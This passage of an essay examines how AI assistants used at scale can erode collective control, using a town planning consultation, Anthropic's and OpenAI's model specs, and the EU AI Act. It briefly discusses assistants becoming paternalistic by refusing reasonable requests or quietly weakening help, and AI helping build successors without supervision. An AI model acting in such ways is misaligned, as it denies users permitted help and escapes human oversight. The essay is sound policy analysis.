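The pledge could instead take effect only if everybody signs. Then nobody gains by holding out, but a single refusal defeats it. If each of a million people has a 99.999 per cent chance of signing, the chance that all of them sign is about 1 in 22,000. A large group therefore usually needs a rule that binds people who haven't agreed to it, and such a rule requires a government or something like one.

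Warnings still help, because people who understand the trap are more likely to vote for such a rule. Warnings can also be enough by themselves when only a few companies or countries need to agree. And sometimes people don't know that others want the same change, so telling them might be enough.

AI advice also helps only if people listen to it. One reply to Davidson raises the question of why leaders so often appoint or believe bad advisers when better ones are available, and cites Steven Byrnes, who calls this pattern "conservation of wisdom". In one of Byrnes's examples, Hugo Chávez could have asked the world's best economists about price controls in Venezuela, and they would have advised against them. An AI adviser might not have changed his policy.

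### Completing a task and governing

In November 2026, AI companies publicly disputed how much to hand over to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. It also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical cases. He had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

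Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He opposes letting AI govern society, which he distinguished from letting it complete a task such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, according to Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He compared the question to older arguments that autocracy's efficiency doesn't justify giving up self-determination. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), he didn't address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its original report.

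Leaders at rival companies had already spoken against giving up control. Alexandr Wang of Meta rejected a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a terrible idea. Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. At OpenAI, Dean Ball had criticised a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable rather than good. All these companies sell systems that automate work, so their leaders' statements are weak evidence of what they would do if human control reduced sales.

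Amodei's distinction is clear for a single task, because an AI that drives one passenger home isn't governing anyone. But suppose one system drives all the cars in a city, which make 500,000 trips a day, and it sends 2 per cent of them, or 10,000 cars a day, down a quiet residential street to save each passenger 30 seconds. Every passenger approved her own trip, but a council that chose to send that traffic there would be making policy.

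A system can be said to govern if its rule settles a disputed question for people who didn't choose the rule and can't realistically change it. This is a better test than scale, because a spellchecker makes a huge number of corrections without governing anyone, since people mostly agree about spelling and can ignore the corrections. The traffic system meets the test if residents have no way to object, but not if the city sets the priorities, publishes the results and can order a different route.

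The Straits Times reported that Claude had written over 90 per cent of Anthropic's codebase by September 2026. By the same test, this alone doesn't show that Claude governs anything, since whoever writes code doesn't necessarily decide what it is for. It would be more worrying if the code determined how a model treats millions of people and nobody at the company could understand or replace it.

Castro reports that Amodei makes exceptions of his own and might slow or stop automation that threatens severe job disruption or lets AI help build its successors without adequate human supervision. In both cases, many completed tasks can add up to an outcome nobody chose. Amodei's distinction is useful, but it provides no way to recognize when the tasks have reached that point.

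### Where the disagreement lies

Several of these disputes are about facts. Researchers could find out whether firms that keep people in charge fall far behind, whether better advice helps large groups cooperate, and whether shareholders can still change what an AI-run company does. The evidence so far comes mostly from analogies and small models, and either side could turn out to be right.

Other disagreements are about what "aligned" means. Kulveit calls an AI aligned if it does what its developer wants and approves of, and resolves conflicts between those wants without doing anything egregiously bad. He agrees that gradual disempowerment would require misalignment if "aligned" meant doing what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. But Davidson says that even if AI were aligned only in Kulveit's weaker sense, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that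 seeks power. So a shared definition removes only part of their disagreement, and the rest is again about facts.

People also disagree, because of their values, about whether power held by a few humans counts as human control. One commenter on Mowshowitz's essay argues that humanity's potential would technically be fulfilled even if one billionaire took over the earth and killed almost everyone else, as long as AIs still took orders from him. Another commenter calls this disgusting. Davidson considers extreme concentration of power a serious danger, but treats it as separate from everyone losing power.

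If a few dozen owners made all the important decisions, society would not be under collective control. So Davidson could be right that some people will stay in power, even if most people who control their own assistants have no say in where their society is going.

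## What assistants, developers and public bodies can do beyond asking the user

When an assistant suggests drainage to a resident, it can see her message and any documents she has shared, but not the 2,999 other conversations in which copies of the same model lead to the same sentence. Its developer can study conversations in bulk and change how every copy responds, but doesn't know who has seen the freight yard under water or what the planning office needs to hear. The council knows what its planning office needs and can make rules for the whole consultation, but it doesn't see any of the conversations.

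Developers already study their models' behaviour across many conversations. *Claude's values across models and languages* (Anthropic, 2026) measured the values that Claude expressed in 300,000 real conversations and placed them on four scales. A scale might run from emotional warmth to rigour. A single user is unlikely to notice a slight leaning of this kind, but it can explain much of the variation in what a large crowd chooses. However, Anthropic can't learn from a study of Claude's answers whether a council found out about a flood.

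### Imagining a thousand users

Anthropic publishes a description of how it wants Claude to behave and uses it in training. In this document, *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to imagine 1,000 different people sending it the same message, because so many people write to Claude that its decisions about how to answer are "more like policies than individual choices". If 1,000 people ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed, Claude should tell them what not to combine, because most are curious or want to stay safe and the information is easy to find.

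Suppose 1,000 people ask Claude the same question. If 999 of them each gain one unit of benefit from the answer and one uses it to do 500 units of harm, answering is worth it on balance. If that person could do 5,000 units of harm, Claude should decline, even though nearly everyone who asks is harmless.

This sum works because each person's use of the answer has a separate effect, and the effects add up. The drainage suggestion is different because any one resident could reasonably make it, and it hides the witnesses to the flood only because so many residents get it. If Claude sorted the residents into harmless and harmful users, it would find only harmless ones.

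Askell and colleagues' exercise looks for the best response given everyone who might plausibly send a message. To cover this case, Claude could also consider what happens when all those people use that response. If it is about to suggest drainage to one resident, it can infer, without seeing other conversations, that other copies will suggest drainage to many more. It could then tell her that officials will probably hear a lot about drainage, and that the date she saw the water would be more useful. Models don't yet reason this way reliably, judging by the nine agents that had the same evidence and all sent their jobs to one server.

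Askell and colleagues warn that Claude's errors can "be duplicated across conversations", which could make them more serious or harder to correct. They give this as a reason for Claude not to act on its own. If it discovers evidence of fraud during a task, for instance, it should normally raise concerns or stop work instead of doing something drastic. This is sensible advice about unusual actions, but it steers Claude back to conventional behaviour, such as drafting a planning comment for someone who wants one, and copies of Claude duplicate that behaviour too.

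Askell and colleagues' discussion of honesty comes closer to the town's problem. Claude talks to many people at once, so nudging them toward its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Askell and colleagues want Claude to help people weigh evidence for themselves and to avoid "a homogenization of views". The concern applies equally to drainage, although that isn't exactly a view Claude is promoting.

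### Refusing as one of many hands

Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid damaging the structures that people use to debate, decide and govern themselves. The concern, which *Gradual Disempowerment* also raises, is that AI could replace people who might refuse orders. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to think of itself as one, or perhaps many, of the "many hands" that an illegitimate seizure of power requires, and to refuse to help, even if the request comes from the company itself.

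An AI model that can refuse unlawful orders would restore some of the protection lost when AI replaces the caseworkers in a benefits office. But copies of one model will tend to refuse together or comply together. Suppose each of 100 caseworkers has a 60 per cent chance of refusing an unlawful order and decides independently. The chance that at least half of them refuse is about 98 per cent. If copies of one model do all their work and always decide alike, with the same 60 per cent chance of refusing, there is a 40 per cent chance that they all comply.

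A model that refused 99 per cent of such orders would do at least as well as the caseworkers, so a lot depends on training. Some evidence suggests that written principles help. Anthropic found that training on documents about the constitution, and on stories about AIs behaving admirably, improved alignment even in tests very different from those documents.

Most delegation doesn't look like a power grab, though. Askell and colleagues suggest three questions for judging whether someone is using or gaining power legitimately: whether the process is fair, whether the person remains accountable and whether they act openly. A council that cuts its planning office from twenty officials to two could do well on all three. Askell and colleagues also consider reliance on AI acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. The residents would probably endorse their own reliance, since each saved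 time and believes what she sent.

### Whose job it is to benefit humanity

According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's published rules for its models, benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own. The models should instead follow a chain of command in which some of OpenAI's rules outrank any developer or user request. OpenAI accepts that some people will disagree with the result in particular cases.

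Its main reason is that it values people's autonomy and intellectual freedom. If it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own idea of what is good for society, it would be "in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It expects AI to become something like basic internet infrastructure, so it wants few rules that nobody can override. In one of its examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first making the user justify the business ethically.

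OpenAI also has practical reasons for writing explicit rules. A model has information only from the current interaction, which rarely shows what the user will do with an answer or what safeguards exist elsewhere. For example, an assistant might hold back a planning comment to protect the consultation because nothing in the conversation showed that the council had already interviewed everyone who lives by the yard. Explicit rules also give people something definite to criticise and change, whereas a rule only to be helpful and safe would leave the details to the model.

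But OpenAI has to choose some response policy. Many of its rules are defaults, which apply unless a user or developer asks for something else. If the default is to write a complete comment, and 5 per cent of residents ask for another kind of help, the other 95 per cent get a complete comment. That default could change a consultation as much as a rule designed to protect it.

Anthropic and OpenAI also differ less than their statements about humanity suggest. Both set some absolute limits and let businesses and users adjust much of the rest. Anthropic publishes its constitution partly so that people can tell intended from unintended behaviour and give feedback, and OpenAI gives much the same reason for publishing its Model Spec. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution*, an essay from OpenAI's side, groups some of Claude's safety rules with those in the Model Spec, but favours giving less weight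 to broad principles.

The main difference is that Anthropic gives Claude more room to weigh harm to society when no specific rule forbids a request. Askell and colleagues compare Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect other people. But those codes are usually written by a public body rather than by contractors, and people can object to them. Where no code exists, Claude has to work out for itself what one should contain.

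### What developers risk by steering

An assistant that tries to protect society can easily become paternalistic. Askell and colleagues don't want Claude to refuse reasonable requests because of unlikely harms, to water down its help without telling the user, or to ask more questions than a simple task needs. An assistant that made residents think harder before writing anything for them might do all three. This would most hurt residents with little time or weak English, who have the most to gain from a draft.

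A developer that steers its users may also lose some of them. Suppose 6,000 of the town's residents use one company's assistant, and it starts asking for their reasons before it drafts anything. A fifth of them find this annoying and switch to an assistant that writes a finished draft immediately. If the drafts they get there are no worse than their old ones, the town still gains, because it receives 4,800 comments based on people's own reasons instead of none.

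The town could lose if the rival assistant is worse, say because it pads every comment with stock objections. Let g be what the town gains from each user who stays, h what it loses from each user who leaves, and d the share who leave. The change helps the town only if

(1 − d) × g > d × h, which means d < g/(g + h).

If each user who leaves harms the town three times as much as each user who stays helps it, the town benefits only if fewer than a quarter of users leave.

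The company loses a fifth of its users, while the town gets the benefit. Users have a reason to leave, as in the grid experiments, where the assistant that also served the bystander earned its user fewer points. If every developer made the same change, users couldn't switch to a less demanding assistant, but each company does better by leaving the change to its rivals. Companies therefore face the same problem as the letter writers.

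If Anthropic decided that Claude should draw out residents' own observations, consultations in many towns might improve. But even if the rule were popular and well meant, a company would be deciding how people address their councils, which comes close to governing them. Residents wouldn't have voted for the rule, and the company could reverse it in the next model.

Both companies have tried to limit this danger. OpenAI has made many changes to its rules in response to public feedback, although its own staff give final approval. Anthropic counts an illegitimate seizure of power by Anthropic among the most catastrophic outcomes, but if Claude's principals disagree about safety, Anthropic makes the final decision through its official processes. These safeguards may prevent abuse without letting the public decide anything, and a suggestion that a company is free to ignore isn't control in Chin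 and colleagues' sense. The version of *Claude's Constitution* online in late November 2026 also leaves gaps, since it applies to general-access models and Anthropic has specialised models that don't fully fit it.

This problem would be smaller if a council set the policy for its own consultation. Both companies let organisations that build on their models change much of the models' default behaviour, so the council could offer a commenting tool that starts by asking what people have seen at the yard. For residents who used their own assistants instead, the consultation page could ask for first-hand observations. If a resident shared that page with Claude, Claude should treat any instructions in it as information rather than orders, but it could pass the question on to the resident. People who disliked the arrangement could complain to their councillors and vote them out.

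### Three ways to help with one comment

An assistant could help a resident with her comment in at least three ways.

- *Finished draft*: it suggests points and writes a complete comment, which she approves.
- *Reasons first*: it asks what she knows and wants, then writes a draft from her answers, which she approves.
- *Reading help*: it explains the plan and answers her questions, but she writes the comment herself.

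The town example has so far assumed that ten thousand residents write to the council whatever help they get. But people sometimes give up when there is more to do. The table shows how the consultation might turn out if some residents gave up. Its figures are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Kind of help | Comments sent | Comments that mention drainage | Witnesses among those |
|---|---|---|---|
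| Finished draft | 10,000 | 3,000 | 200 (1 in 15) |
| Reasons first | 8,500 | 450 | 150 (1 in 3) |
| Reading help | 4,000 | 200 | 80 (2 in 5) |

A resident who receives a finished draft seems to have good individual control, because she gets what she asked for in a couple of minutes and can change any of it. If the assistant asks for her reasons first, she has at least as much control, since she supplies the content as well as approving the text, but it takes her longer. If the assistant offers only reading help, the effect on her control depends on how well she writes. A confident writer loses only time, but someone who struggles to write English may never send her comment. If she had asked for a draft, offering only reading help would override her choice.

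The options rank differently on collective control. The finished draft does worst because the witnesses don't stand out. Reading help makes them most prominent among the drainage comments, but fewer than half of them write in. With reading help, the council also hears mainly from people who find writing easy, who may want different things from their neighbours. With the reasons-first option, most of the witnesses still write in and are fairly easy to find. If the guesses in the table are roughly right, this option probably serves the town best. The experiment in which AI only polished people's metaphors is also evidence for it.

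Asking residents for their reasons first can still go wrong. An assistant that asks "Are you worried about drainage?" has again supplied the point itself, so its questions need to be open. Some residents have no particular reasons and only want the council to count them for or against the houses. If the assistant presses them, they may make something up. A one-line comment would serve them and the officials better.

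### Measures that an approval rate leaves out

Residents might approve nearly every draft with either of the first two kinds of help, so researchers would learn little from approval rates about how the two differ. Measuring how much each comment depends on who sent it would be more useful. Researchers could ask residents to write down their main concern before using an assistant. Suppose there are four equally common concerns, and a reader can always tell from a comment which one its author had. Each comment then carries 2 bits of information about its author's concern. If the assistant turns a random half of the comments into the same all-purpose letter, the average falls to 1 bit. If it turns all of them into that letter, the average is 0 bits, even if residents approved every letter.

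A resident can also change her mind for good reasons after learning something from the assistant, and this measure would count that as a loss. Asking her again a week later and having her explain the change would help distinguish it from a real loss.

Comments might reflect residents' views well and still have no effect, so researchers should also look at the decision. They could run mock consultations about an imaginary site, show 2 per cent of participants a photograph of it under water, and see whether the mock officials learn that it floods. Everyone in each consultation would need the same kind of help. If researchers mixed the three kinds in one town, the officials would receive a mixture of comments, and the study could miss an effect that depends on the total. This makes the research expensive, because twenty consultations of 200 people for each kind of help would need 12,000 participants.

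It is easier to test whether the town could go back to doing the work itself. If a comment takes three minutes to read, ten thousand comments take 500 hours. Twenty officials each reading six hours a day would finish in just over four days, but two would need more than eight working weeks. An office could run a yearly drill in which staff handle a small consultation without an assistant, and record how long they take and what they miss.

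Even two officials would have time to read a sample. If 200 of the ten thousand comments come from witnesses, a random sample of 150 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of theirs, and takes seven and a half hours to read. But if assistants offer users finished drafts, about 45 of those 150 comments would mention drainage, and an official might easily overlook the few from people who had seen the water. Sampling would therefore work better if users gave their own reasons first.

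### Deciding together what to delegate

Drills and samples help once a council has delegated a task, but more people than the planning office have an interest in whether it should delegate the task at all. Bachmann and colleagues approach such decisions through *social choice theory*, which studies how to combine people's conflicting preferences into one decision. They describe an AI system as a function

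Y = f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ),

where X is the input, P₁ to Pₙ are the stated preferences of the people it affects, and Y is the outcome. Many current systems ignore those preferences or have no way to receive them.

With this description, researchers can test AI systems much as theorists test voting rules. The *participation* rule requires that nobody gets an outcome she likes less because she stated her preferences. The *unanimity* rule requires that the system never choose one outcome when everybody prefers another available one. Real systems will sometimes break these rules, so Bachmann and colleagues propose counting how often they do. They also suggest checking whether people prefer the outcome the system produces without using anyone's input, which would mean that their input had made things worse.

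The officials' assistant could pass these tests, and the town could still build on ground that floods. The tests take people's stated preferences as given, but another assistant had helped the townspeople state theirs. A rule of proportional influence might not help either. It would let a group making up 2 per cent of the people influence at least 2 per cent of decisions. That is fair to the witnesses as residents, but it isn't enough if this is the one decision that should depend on what they know. Bachmann and colleagues allow more weight for people whom a decision affects more, but somebody has to find those people first.

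The approach seems more useful for deciding in advance whether to use AI. People can agree on conditions that a system must meet before anyone deploys it, such as low bias in a tool that screens job applications. They can vote on which measures matter, and take the median of the thresholds that different groups propose, because the median is hard to manipulate. A council could use the same method to cap the share of planning decisions that an AI assistant drafts. Suppose five groups propose caps of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent. The mean and the median are both 30. If the last group exaggerates and proposes 100, the mean rises to 40 but the median stays at 30.

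Bachmann and colleagues want people to authorise each use of AI separately, and assume for now that these authorisations are independent. This could recreate the problem of the closed railway at a higher level. Suppose a council votes separately on using AI to summarise comments, draft decisions and prepare its side of appeals, and each use removes six of the planning office's twenty posts. Councillors might reasonably approve all three, even though few of them would have voted to be left with two officials. One remedy is to state in each proposal how many people could still do the work without AI if the proposal passed.

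### Totals and limits

A council also needs to know how much of the work AI already does. A developer can count what people ask its own models to do, but that count leaves out its rivals' users and doesn't show what share of all planning decisions it represents. The planning office knows how many decisions it makes, but it may not know which ones its staff wrote with AI, since many employees hide their use of it.

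Useful public statistics would combine what both of them know. For each societal function, they could show the share of cases in which AI wrote the first draft, how often a person changed the substance, and how many staff could have handled the case without AI. Employers would have to let staff report their AI use without punishment. Publishing the statistics wouldn't solve the problem, but it would give voters some evidence on which to base a rule.

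Public bodies could set different limits for different sectors. A fairly mild limit is to reserve a random tenth of cases for people who work without AI. Suppose an office handles 2,000 cases a year, and each takes five hours by hand or one hour with an assistant. The office would need 10,000 hours to do every case by hand, 2,000 to do every case with the assistant, and 2,800 with the reserve, which keeps nine-tenths of the time savings. Staff would stay in practice by handling 200 cases a year themselves, and they could compare those cases with the rest to look for the assistant's mistakes.

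Limits also have problems. Staff may break them, as many reviewers seem to have done under ICML's ban, and people whose cases are in the slower tenth could fairly complain about the wait. A limit can also protect jobs or habits that are no longer useful, so it makes sense to require a new vote on it every few years.

### What Europe's oversight duty leaves out

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants or authorities use to assess benefit claims. A company that supplies such a system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice faults, remain aware that people tend to trust machines too much, and disregard, override or stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training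 and authority.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 requires much more than an approval button. For example, when authorities use AI to identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. A planning officer with the training and authority the Act requires would be much less likely to sign a bad draft out of habit.

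But the duty in Article 14 applies to each system and to the organisations that supply and use it. An overseer can decide not to use the system in a particular case. A planning officer, for example, can reject a draft and write his own. Article 14 doesn't require the organisation to keep enough staff to handle all its cases without the system. Thousands of offices could comply while the profession as a whole lost the ability to work without AI.

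The duty also wouldn't apply to most of the freight yard consultation, even if the town were in the EU. Residents use general chatbots, and helping someone write to a council isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Summarising planning comments probably isn't either. Even for listed uses, the Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a person's assessment.

Other parts of the Act do deal with scale. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce *systemic risks*, which include foreseeable harm to society as a whole. A regulator could use this to ask a developer what would happen if one model helped to write most of a country's planning comments. Public bodies must also assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before first using it. But each assessment covers only one system, so an agency that adopted ten could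 assess them all without working out how much of its work people could still take back.
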